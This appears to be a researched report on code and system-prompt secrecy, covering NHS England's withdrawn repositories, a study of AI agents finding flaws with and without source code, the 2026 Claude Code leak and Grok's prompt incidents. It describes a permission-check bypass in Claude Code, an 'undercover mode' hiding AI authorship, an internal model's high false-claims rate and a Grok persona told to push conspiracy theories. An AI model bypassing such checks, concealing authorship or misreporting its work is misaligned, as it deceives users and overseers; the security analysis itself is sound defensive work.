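They recommended that public bodies keep code open by default. A team that wants an exception should write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what publishing the code would add and how harm could realistically follow. Exceptions should be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved. Every public system also needs a named owner, a contact for reporting flaws, automated checks and agreed repair times. If a team cannot manage this, its leaders should provide the staff or retire the system rather than hide the code.

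Both sides would keep some configuration secret. GDS and DSIT assumed that no team would publish passwords, internal network addresses, administrators' entry points or security thresholds. Under their rules, the developer of the chemical distributor's office assistant could publish the code that connects its subagents and still withhold the 0.8 threshold at which its classifier acts. NHS England listed configuration detail and architectural decisions together and made both private.

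### The NHS case since May

GDS and DSIT added six considerations for leaders thinking of closing code. NHS England's case has since partly tested them.

They warned that closing code after publication may not remove access to it, because other people may have copied it. Independent researchers had archived the affected NHS England code by the middle of May, according to OpenSSF. *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (Jenny List, 2026) describes a public list of repositories that UK government bodies have withdrawn. The person who compiles the list also keeps copies. Old copies lose value as engineers change the programs, so closure protects new code better than old code.

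Another warning was that closure can become a "one-way door", since private code diverges from other teams' versions and takes more work to publish again. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026), written for the Free Software Foundation Europe, found no sign of a reversal after six months. It reported that roughly a third of the repositories in four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, including at least 152 since the beginning of September.

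According to OpenSSF, counts from different sources already ranged from nearly 200 repositories to more than 850 in mid-May. Näder's organisation, which campaigns for publicly funded code to be open, counts 152 repositories missing from their earlier public addresses, some of which could have moved. Anyone can check this figure because it relies on the public list that List describes. Six months is too short to show that a closure is permanent, though it does make "temporarily" doubtful.

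GDS and DSIT also thought that private repositories could create a false sense of security and make repairs seem less urgent. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened at NHS England, partly because the code is now private.

Their claim that openness exposes problems sooner fits the NHS case well, because the warning came from outsiders who had examined open code. They are also right that defenders can use the same AI tools, but this is a weaker argument for openness, since NHS England can scan its own private code.

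The last consideration was that if one body closes its code by citing AI in broad terms, others can easily do the same. OpenSSF expects them to. List's account covers withdrawals across government but doesn't give the reasons for them, so it can't confirm this.

If NHS England had written threat models, it would probably have kept much of its code open. The withdrawn repositories include code for vaccination and screening services, for which a team could plausibly describe how a criminal group might reach patients' records. But they also include code that produces health statistics and documents on interoperability standards, which exist so that other people's software can work with the NHS. It is difficult to describe a realistic harm from publishing either of those. GDS has little power to insist on threat models, though. OpenSSF points out that NHS England has considerable independence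 and that enforcement of GDS standards is inconsistent.

### AI flaw-finding with and without the source code

Neither NHS England nor GDS quantified how much source code helps an AI attacker. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since measured this for one kind of flaw.

Yang and colleagues took 132 real flaws, all public and already fixed, from open-source programs. In each case, the program runs as written but breaks one of its own rules, for instance by letting one shopper read another's order. The researchers set up working copies of the programs and removed names and other identifying clues. They gave each of six AI agents access to the running program with limited permissions, and in half of its attempts the agent could also read the source code. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. A hidden check recorded whether the rule had actually been broken,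 so an agent's mistaken claim of success did not count.

| Model | Found without source | Found with source | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% | 13.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 2.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 6.1 |
| All six | 11.1% | 18.1% | 6.9 |

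Every agent did better with the source code, and overall they succeeded about 1.6 times as often as without it. Between them, the six agents found 58 of the flaws with the code and 36 of those same 58 without it. Hiding the code would have protected the other 22 from all six agents. That is a real benefit, but much smaller than one would expect from the comparison with a vault, and "incremental" seems a fair word for it.

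Yang and colleagues also restored the product names and version numbers for 20 of the flaws, and the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. In about a quarter of those runs, the agent used prior knowledge of particular vulnerabilities. The 20 flaws were a selected group, so this gain is not directly comparable with the gain from source code. Cal.com and NHS England cannot hide what their services are, and models may have been trained on their old code. Secrecy would help an organisation that never published anything more than one that closes its code after years in the open.

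The experiment may understate the value of source code, because the programs were open source and the models could have seen parts of them before. Stronger models might also use the code better. Yang and colleagues gave the models a larger budget for ten unsolved flaws, but GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts. The other models succeeded five times without source code and three times with it, too few to compare.

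Higher success rates for AI flaw-finding usually come from easier tasks. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), for example, cites 84.5% for Claude Code with the model GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test in which the agent receives the source code and a description of a known flaw and has to reproduce the flaw.

### Rebuilding code that nobody published

Before a company ships a program, it usually compiles the source code into machine instructions, which people can hardly read. Reversing this used to take a lot of patient work, which protected closed software. Language models now do part of that work. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) lists several tools, including LLM4Decompile, which turns machine instructions back into something like source code, and DeGPT, which simplifies such code, renames its variables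 and adds comments to make it easier to read.

An attacker who rebuilds a program's code must still find flaws in it. *VulDec* (2026), a paper on a system that looks for flaws in compiled programs, notes that conventional detectors tend to do worse or fail on reconstructed code. Anthropic, however, reports that Mythos Preview has reverse-engineered closed-source software and produced working exploits. Compiling protects software less than it used to, but nobody has measured how much less in a test like that of Yang and colleagues, attacking the same compiled programs with and without their source.

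None of this lets an attacker rebuild a program that stays on somebody else's server, such as Cal.com's production code, the server side of an NHS website, or an agent's orchestrator if the developer runs it. If the office assistant were a program on each employee's laptop, its developer should expect somebody to reconstruct the scaffold, and hiding the source would delay that by less each year.

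### Finding flaws and repairing them

The UK government has tried using AI to find flaws in its own public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine organisations used frontier models to scan public repositories. The sessions produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting the cost of staff time to check them. Staff fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

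Openness made the work easier, because the code had passed a review before publication and departments could send it to AI companies with little further checking. But the models traced flaws across the boundaries between services, which supports NHS England's fear about architecture. Outsiders can also attack a public repository itself, although GDS and DSIT wrote that publishing source code does not create weaknesses. One critical flaw depended on the repository being public and let an outsider trigger an automated process there and run their own code.

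Outsiders can run the same scans. Chris Nesbitt-Smith, of the security firm ControlPlane, used Claude models to scan 349 codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them, Kobie reports. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reports more than 100 serious flaws. In one repository, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working credential for its internal document sites publicly visible for 18 months. Because the code was public, a researcher could report the mistake, but anyone else could have used the credential during that time. A private repository would have been safer in this case, although the underlying mistake was storing a credential in the repository at all.

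AI gives attackers an advantage that secrecy doesn't remove, because they can stop at the first flaw that works, while defenders have to check every reported flaw. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, warns that models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in correct code. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's count of 23,019 findings across more than a thousand open-source projects. The company estimated that 6,202 of the findings were of high or critical severity, and its public dashboard showed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities. Some suppliers have sped up their patching, and Anthropic mentions a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with over five times the usual number of patches. Volunteers who maintain free software may find that pace harder to match.

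In October 2026 this gap between finding and fixing affected much of the web. Many websites run on PHP, an open-source programming language. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from the security company Wiz, whose researchers discovered a critical flaw in PHP on 19 August with the help of AI models from Google and OpenAI. Within two days they had confirmed that an attacker could take over sites built with Drupal and WordPress, two popular publishing programs, without logging in. They told the PHP security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the report four weeks later and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after receiving it. Even if nobody found the flaw before Wiz, an attacker with similar models had two months to find it before any patch existed.

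The main question about NHS England is how it used any time it gained by closing its code. The Record gives DSIT figures for the UK public sector as a whole, where the median time to fix flaws other than those in internet domain settings has fallen from 53 days to 32. An organisation at that median would have fixed half of the flaws it knew about on 29 April by the end of May. On those figures, a closure of a few months to clear a backlog would have been easier to defend than the withdrawals Näder counted in the autumn, especially without the published assessment that Abed had expected. NHS England could point out that AI keeps finding new flaws, but that is a reason to keep code private indefinitely, and NHS England had announced a pause.

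## The Claude Code source leak of March 2026

A month before NHS England told its staff to hide their code, Anthropic accidentally published the source code for the scaffold of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code runs on developers' own computers, where it edits files and executes commands, while the Claude model it depends on runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic had kept the scaffold's code private, whereas OpenAI and Google had published the code of their competing agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

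### How the code became public

Anthropic's engineers write Claude Code in TypeScript. Before each release, a tool called a bundler merges and compresses their files into JavaScript that is very hard for people to read. The bundler can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. Companies that want to keep their code private leave this file out of the release.

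Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* explains that the bundler makes source maps by default and that Anthropic's packaging settings had no rule to exclude them. The release reached npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, at 22:36 UTC on 30 March, according to registry data quoted in hari7261's *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026). Just under ten hours later, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the start-up Solayer Labs, posted a link to the code on X, VentureBeat (2026) reports. The code contained about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files.

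Trend Micro found the source code inside the debugging file, whereas Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes a file that pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. In both accounts, anyone could get the code without breaking into a system. In a statement to Nolan for *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026), Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nolan adds that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

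The leak did not include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, customer data or credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026). Anyone who copied the scaffold still had to pay for access to Claude or connect another model.

Some of the leaked information was also known already. Everyone who installed Claude Code had the compressed program on their computer, and Axios notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered it before the leak. The leak on 31 March gave them the original names, the engineers' comments and a readable version of features that Anthropic had not yet released.

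### What outsiders learned

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the leaked scaffold with those of ten other agents and counts 43 tools in Claude Code. The scaffold loads some tool descriptions only when the model needs them, which saves space in the model's input. Tools that only read can run at the same time, but tools that change something run one at a time unless their programmer has marked them as safe. A subagent can start from a copy of the main agent's input that the server has already processed, which makes it cheaper to run.

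The memory system keeps a short index in the model's input at all times. The index points to files on particular topics, which the agent opens when it needs them. VentureBeat reports that the instructions tell the model to treat its memory as a hint and to check it against the project's actual code.

A lot of the program handles permissions. Users and their employers can write rules that allow a command, forbid it or require approval. According to VentureBeat, more than 2,500 lines check commands before they run. The code confirmed that Claude Code treats certain files in a project folder as trusted instructions, even though a stranger may have written the project.

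The unreleased features included a background agent that keeps working while the user is away and a feature that tidies the agent's memory during idle periods. Comments in the code listed a "false claims" rate of 29–30% for the latest version of an internal model, up from 16.7% for an earlier one. Instructions called "undercover mode" told Claude not to reveal internal information when Anthropic's staff contributed to public software projects, and VentureBeat reports that the mode also kept signs of AI authorship out of the project's history. Trend Micro describes a feature that adds fake tool definitions to Claude Code's traffic to hinder rivals who try to train their own models on that traffic.

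These details matter to different people:

| Detail in the code | Use to an attacker | Use to a rival | Use to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command checks | High: mistakes are visible | Some | High: users can test whether their rules work |
| Subagent and memory design | Some | High | Slight |
| Unreleased background agent | Slight | High: shows Anthropic's plans | Some: buyers can prepare for it |
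| Fake tool definitions | Slight | High: a rival can filter them out | Slight |
| "Undercover mode" | Slight | Slight | High: project maintainers may want to know who wrote a contribution |
| Internal error rate | Slight | Some: a yardstick for its own model | Some, but limited without a description of the test |

The reason to keep most of the half-million lines secret was probably competition rather than security. Only the fake tool definitions clearly needed secrecy to work, like Swire's covered pit. The command checks should have worked just as well if everyone could read them.

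The leak contained few items of public interest, and Anthropic could have disclosed each of them in a paragraph without releasing any code. Customers would like to know that a model makes false claims 30% of the time, but they could not interpret that error rate without knowing which tasks it came from. A public disclosure would therefore need to describe the tasks, which a comment written for colleagues did not need to do.

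Barbaste and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of thirteen scaffolds left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) used the open Codex CLI as its example of a commercial coding agent. The leak let Barbaste and colleagues compare Claude Code with its main competitors, which a one-paragraph description would not have allowed.

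### Copies, takedowns and fake downloads

Developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company sent GitHub takedown notices under US copyright law, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one of them belonged to a developer known as Theo, whose copy of an Anthropic repository contained none of the leaked code. Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies of it, according to a PCMag report reposted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

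Rewritten versions were harder to remove, because copyright protects the text of a program rather than the ideas in it. SecurityWeek cites a report that two developers, Sigrid Jin and Yeachan Heo, used ten AI agents to recreate the program in a few hours. Claw Code, a community rewrite in Python and Rust, gained about 100,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) within days. Its developers call it a clean-room version, meaning that it was written by people who had not seen the original code, but Barbaste and colleagues describe it as derived from the leak.

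It is less clear that Anthropic's large competitors benefited. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July versions of eight scaffolds. By July, Codex had adopted the exact names that Claude Code uses for its hooks, the points where users can attach their own programs, and had added a tool for importing Claude Code sessions. OpenHands, an open-source agent, could now read Claude Code's plugin format. But none of these changes required the leaked source. Anthropic uses the hook names in its public release notes, and a company that wants to attract Claude Code's users has good reason to support their existing files.

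Trend Micro found that within 24 hours of the news, criminals were offering fake "leaked Claude Code" downloads on GitHub that installed a password stealer and a program for routing other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. The company scanned 104 repositories with related keywords that were created in the week after the leak and confirmed that two of them spread malware.

The same campaign had been running since February and had imitated more than 25 brands. The harm came from publicity about the leak, not from anything attackers read in the code. Trend Micro wrote that they "did not need the source code itself. They needed the hype." An official release would have given curious developers a safe place to download the code, but it would not have ended the campaign, which also imitated open-source agents such as OpenClaw.

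Another attack coincided with the leak, but the leak did not cause it. On 31 March, somebody planted malware in a popular JavaScript library, and VentureBeat warned that people who installed Claude Code through npm during a roughly three-hour window might have received it.

### The permission flaw

On 2 April the security company Adversa AI reported that when a command was too complex for Claude Code to check fully, the program skipped the user's list of forbidden commands and asked for approval instead. A user at the keyboard could still refuse, but Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* warns that unattended automated systems may approve such requests by default.

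Adversa found the flaw in the leaked code within hours, with help from its own AI agent. The leak made this much easier, because the engineers had explained in comments that they limited the check after the full version made the program freeze. But a careful tester could probably have noticed the problem without the leak, because the faulty check was in the program on every user's computer and the approval request showed that the check was incomplete.

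Outsiders had found other flaws before the leak. According to the advisory database run by GitLab, a software-hosting company, Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate reported one that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.20, and RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported another, fixed in version 1.0.93. They may have found these flaws by testing the program, reading its compressed code or using the source code that leaked in February 2025.

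SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* attributes the flaw to the limit Anthropic placed on its checks. The leaked code showed that Anthropic had already written a newer command checker that applied the forbidden list correctly, but had not switched it on in public versions. Outside testing could not have revealed this. A company can have good reasons to hold back a new component, such as bugs elsewhere in it, but customers who relied on the forbidden list could not ask about those reasons while the code was secret.

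It is unclear when users received the fix. On 4 April Adversa added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90. According to npm, that version was published late on 1 April, two days after the faulty release and a day before Adversa's report. Adversa based its note on a phrase about forbidden commands in the release notes. In the full notes, reproduced by NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, the phrase appears in a list of fixes to the tool for PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, but Adversa had tested commands in Bash, a different language.

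Anthropic's *Changelog* lists more fixes to Bash permissions on 8, 9 and 17 April. One of the 9 April fixes addresses another case in which Claude Code asked for approval when it should have refused. A customer reading the notes could be fairly confident of having the fix by mid-April, but could not be sure of having it on 1 April.

Adversa tested the flaw but reported no attacks that used it, and SecurityWeek's account mentions none either. In some of Adversa's tests, Claude recognised an obviously harmful command and refused to run it even though the permission check had failed. The lack of recorded attacks is only modest reassurance, because Adversa found that the program left no log entry when it skipped the list. A victim whose passwords were stolen would have had trouble tracing the theft to Claude Code.

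Adversa also published the details while still advising readers what to do "until Anthropic deploys a fix". If version 2.1.90 did not contain that fix, Adversa had given attackers a description of an open flaw, which is what coordinated disclosure is meant to delay.

### Comparing Claude Code with Codex and Gemini CLI

Simple counts of reported flaws can't show whether publishing a scaffold makes it safer. If it does, Codex and Gemini CLI might have fewer serious flaws than Claude Code, or get repairs sooner.

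More researchers study popular products, so these products can have more reported flaws without being less secure. Suppose two scaffolds each contain 20 flaws, and each researcher has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw. If ten researchers study the first scaffold and two study the second, they will find about eight flaws in the first and two in the second. The first will look four times as dangerous, even though both have the same number of flaws. After 31 March, thousands of developers were reading Claude Code, so we would expect its reported flaws to rise even if the code were improving.

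Attackers also have more to gain from a widely used agent. VentureBeat put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year, with many large companies among its customers. A criminal choosing which agent to attack would prefer one with many valuable users, whether or not its source code was public.

Repair times have a different problem, which is that they depend on the chosen start date. The repair of the permission flaw could be timed from Adversa's publication, but the flaw may already have been fixed by then. It could also be timed from when Anthropic's engineers limited the check, although they seem to have treated that in their internal ticket as a question of speed, not security. For an outside report, the fairest measure runs from the day the developer received it to the day most users had the new version.

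Anthropic does well on the last step. According to GitLab's advisories for both earlier flaws, Claude Code's automatic updates delivered the fix, and Anthropic forced users of the oldest versions to upgrade. Finding out whether OpenAI and Google do better would require the same dates for flaws of similar severity in all three products. The comparison would also have to allow for differences in reporting, since one developer might publish a separate advisory for a flaw that another mentions only briefly in its release notes.

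The scaffolds also differ in their defences. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex combines permission rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit what a command can reach. Gemini CLI also has a built-in sandbox, whereas Claude Code's was optional in the leaked version. A mistake in the permission rules should do less damage if a sandbox is also switched on. This is a design difference, and Anthropic could add the same protection without publishing anything.

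Making a scaffold open source does not make it safe either. Codex and Mini-SWE-agent are both open source, but in the V3AST-Bench tests one model did harm more than twice as often in Codex as in Mini-SWE-agent. Adversa later reported that four command-line coding agents had a related type of flaw involving settings supplied by a project.

Google has since created something close to the before-and-after comparison that Anderson wanted. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that the company stopped serving consumer accounts through Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026. Google directed those users to its Antigravity products, whose new command-line tool Barbaste and colleagues describe as closed source. But Google also changed the programming language, so the new tool did not start with the code and flaws of the open Gemini CLI.

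In a forum thread posted by primaprashant, *Gemini CLI will stop working from June 18, 2026*, one user reported using a few AI agents to extract details of the new tool's browser control and sandbox from the finished program, even though its source was closed.

### Whether the leak made users less safe

One argument that the leak harmed security is that Anthropic had no chance to prepare. A company that plans to publish its code can first review it and fix the flaws it finds. Instead, every flaw in version 2.1.88 became readable at once, along with comments that pointed to awkward compromises. Adversa found a flaw within hours. Criminals with similar AI tools could have worked as fast, and they would have kept quiet about what they found.

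Melissa Bischoping, of the security company Tanium, told SecurityWeek that the code gave "meaningful insight into how the tool handles inputs, enforces permissions and resists abuse". Nolan quotes Roy Paz of LayerX Security, who worried that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers get around safeguards. Nobody can take back the copies of the leaked code, so they will remain useful for attacking anyone who still runs an old version.

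Anderson's arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much outside testing would offset the leak's benefit to attackers. Anthropic's engineers always had the source, so the leak did not speed up their testing. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 800 hours to find a flaw when only the vendor's testers could read the code, and 200 hours when everyone could. To get back to 800 hours, outsiders reading the leaked code would have to raise total testing to four times its previous level.

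Starting from 800 hours overstates the harm, though, because attackers already had the compressed program. If it let them work twice as fast as they could with no code, they would have needed 400 hours before the leak, and outsiders would only have to double the testing to compensate. With thousands of new readers, they could plausibly have done so in the weeks after 31 March, but less plausibly in later months, when the readers had moved on and the leaked version had aged.

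The case that the leak helped rests on what those readers did. Adversa reported a flaw that had weakened a protection for the very users who had set it up, and Anthropic probably fixed it within days. Attackers who had already worked through the compressed code lost an advantage over everyone else. Buyers also received a useful warning. Gidi Cohen, who runs the data security company Bonfy.AI, told IT Brief New Zealand that the flaw showed why companies need independent controls around their data rather than relying only on an agent's own checks.

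The permission fixes of April probably shouldn't be counted among the leak's benefits. The release notes don't connect them to people who read the leaked code, and Anthropic was already making such fixes before the leak. Version 2.1.74, for example, closed a way around company-set approval rules. Similar fixes have continued since.

The leak seems to have helped users who let Claude Code update itself slightly more than it harmed them. They were exposed only briefly to the flaw that Adversa found, and the recorded malware reached people who went looking for leaked software. Users who stayed on an old version faced the risks but didn't get the fixes. A planned release after a security review would have been better for both groups, but it would have given competitors the same half-million lines of code, which may matter more to Anthropic than the effect on security.

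### What Anthropic has published since

The leak has not led Anthropic to develop Claude Code in the open. In July 2026, when the product had reached version 2.1.206, the March snapshot was still the newest source code available to Barbaste and colleagues.

On 17 April, in version 2.1.113, Anthropic replaced Claude Code's bundled JavaScript with a native program made of machine instructions, which makes the scaffold harder to study. Anthropic can also no longer accidentally include a source map for the old JavaScript bundle in the same way. The release notes give no reason for the change. The company may have planned it before the leak, since VentureBeat reported on the day of the leak that Anthropic already recommended a native installer.

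Anthropic still publishes detailed notes on its fixes. The *Changelog* entry for version 2.1.251, from August, lists several cases in which file tools could reach places that the user's rules should have blocked. Attackers can use these notes against people who have not updated. For customers, the notes are the main public record of how often the permission system fails, although customers cannot learn from them how the current checks work.

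## Grok's published instructions and the secrecy of system prompts

Anthropic keeps Claude Code's source private, but since August 2024 it has published part of the instructions for its Claude chat apps. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025. A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour in minutes by rewriting its system prompt, without retraining the model. When the behaviour changes, outsiders who can't read the prompt have trouble telling whether the cause is a new instruction or a fault in the model.

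### How xAI came to publish Grok's prompts

In February 2025, users of X, the social network where Grok answers posts, noticed a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that xAI removed the line after people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Users could find the line because xAI did not stop Grok from showing them its prompt. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reproduces a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin defended this policy: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason."

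On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IT-Online, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change. It also promised stricter internal checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

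Publishing the prompt could only help outsiders notice a bad change, while the internal checks were meant to stop one. Outsiders might still miss the change, because an employee who can bypass the review may also be able to bypass the step that copies the new prompt to GitHub. In February, users had read the prompt Grok was actually running on. From May, they could also consult the published copy, which was easier to search and compare but useful only if xAI kept it accurate.

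### The July 2025 incident

Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI added a line to the public prompts telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them well. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". TechYes reports that xAI's GitHub page showed the line as removed on the evening of Tuesday 8 July.

Anyone could read the line in the prompt history and see roughly when xAI had added and withdrawn it, so it seemed the obvious cause. But xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July to code "upstream" of Grok, meaning code that ran before the model received its input. Wccftech reports that the update was active for 16 hours, which would be until about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

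The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the update let an outdated instruction into Grok's prompt, which made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. xAI quoted some of the text it blamed, including the phrase "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked for that text in the history of the published prompts and did not find it.

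The published files could have been accurate and still lacked the text that xAI blamed. Like the office assistant's scaffold, Grok's software assembles the model's input from several pieces, and xAI had published some of the pieces without the code that combines them. The files may also have been out of date. Willison noted that xAI updated them by hand and recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

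xAI's explanation can be partly checked against the dates. The public line had been in place for about a day or more before the code changed, so if the extremist posts began only on the Monday night, the line alone was probably not enough to cause them. But it was still in place during the 16 hours, and the two instructions could have reinforced each other. Outsiders could have given the model the published prompt with and without the line and compared its answers, but they could not have repeated the test with the full input that Grok received that night, because only xAI had it.

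xAI's explanation may well be right. It was also convenient, since an accident in old code is less embarrassing than an instruction that somebody had deliberately added two days earlier. The company later removed the old code and said it would publish the new prompt. Those steps let people read Grok's new instructions, but they could not settle how much each of the old ones had contributed.

### Using a published prompt to rule out a cause

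A published prompt can also help rule out a suspected instruction. In the same month, users found that the new Grok 4 model often looked up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had no official instruction to do this. Without a public prompt, many people would reasonably have suspected that it did.

xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and therefore searched for what the company or Musk had said. Willison (2025) links to the public record of the first remedy, a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The company said it was also working on a fix to the model itself. Outsiders could therefore see that xAI was using an instruction to correct a habit the model had acquired some other way.

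This kind of reasoning depends on how complete the published record is. xAI had just said that an instruction could reach Grok through old code, so the lack of an order in the public files made one less likely but couldn't rule it out. To rule it out, an independent evaluator would have needed to see the model's complete input for a sample of real conversations. That would raise privacy problems, but a vetted evaluator could do it without xAI publishing anything more.

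### What Anthropic's published prompts leave out

Anthropic publishes both old and current versions of its Claude prompts, which lets readers follow its policies over time. Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The newer prompt had a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics, added within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over training on lyrics. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. A user who is refused a chorus can find the rule and make a good guess at the reason for it.

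The same comparison shows how a partial record can mislead. The Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt did not mention ending conversations, and an AI-written summary of the changes in Willison's collection described the procedure as replaced. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1, its reply described rules for ending a conversation that were still in force and attributed them to one of several blocks of text that the app adds depending on which features are switched on. Other blocks covered memory, past chats, web search and file creation.

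A model can be wrong about its own input, but Anthropic's *System prompts* makes this account plausible. Anthropic states there that it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. A careful reader of the public history could therefore conclude that Anthropic had dropped a rule when it had only stopped publishing it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by listing the names of the unpublished blocks and when it changes them, without revealing their text.

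### Which prompts the four companies publish

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their chat products, while OpenAI and Google did not. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI company that published such prompts. xAI had not withdrawn its files, but it seems to have stopped maintaining them. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's GitHub activity page *grok-prompts by xai-org* showed that the last change had been made six months earlier.

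The position is different for coding agents, because some companies publish those agents' prompts along with the code.

| Company | Main chat prompt | Prompts for tools and features | Prompts for coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes one core version for each current model, plus older ones | Withholds them | Withholds them, though the March 2026 leak exposed Claude Code's |
| xAI | Published from May 2025, but with no changes in the six months to May 2026 | Published some, such as those for the "Grok Explain" feature | None among the files that the Future of Life Institute lists |
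| OpenAI | Withholds it | Withholds them for ChatGPT | Publishes Codex's base instructions |
| Google | Withholds it | Withholds them for Gemini | Published Gemini CLI, but moved consumers to a closed-source tool |

Even when xAI was updating its files, they did not cover the whole product, and they left out a prompt that the public had more reason to see than most of those xAI chose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's list includes the main Grok prompts, the bot on X and text that xAI adds for outside developers, but not the prompts for Grok's personas, such as a "therapist" and a conspiracy theorist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the persona prompts, and that one of them told the model to convince users that conspiracy theories were true.

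Subagent instructions are the hardest to find. In the four companies' chat products, the closest thing to a published subagent prompt may be an xAI prompt for summaries in Grok's DeepSearch feature. For coding agents, outsiders can read any subagent prompts in Codex's open-source code, but Anthropic has not officially published Claude Code's.

Anthropic publishes the prompt for its chat product but not for its coding agent, and OpenAI does the opposite. If attackers gained a lot from reading a prompt, OpenAI would have good reason to hide the one for Codex, which can change files and run commands. The companies' choices are therefore easier to explain by competition and by which products they already develop in the open than by security.

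### OWASP's advice

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* argues that when a leaked prompt causes serious harm, the cause is usually another underlying mistake, such as putting a password in the prompt or leaving the model to decide who can see which records. Software outside the model should make such access decisions.

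OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and warns that attackers could use this information to get around the limit. They could do that only if the model were enforcing the limit. If the bank's payment system rejects a transfer of $5,001, an attacker who has read the prompt has learned only what any customer would learn from that rejection.

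OWASP recommends dividing jobs that need different levels of access among several agents and giving each only the access it needs. The chemical distributor's assistant does this with one subagent that reads web pages and another that sends email. The division still protects the company if somebody publishes both subagents' prompts.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's guidance, from August, widens the category to "hidden context exposure", which covers tool descriptions, company policies that the software retrieves for the model, and other text that users do not see. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the advice to assume "that hidden context is discoverable". OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and ranks it eighth of ten risks. That ranking is mostly expert opinion, since a practitioner vote counts for three-quarters of it and 7,714 recorded incidents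 for one quarter.

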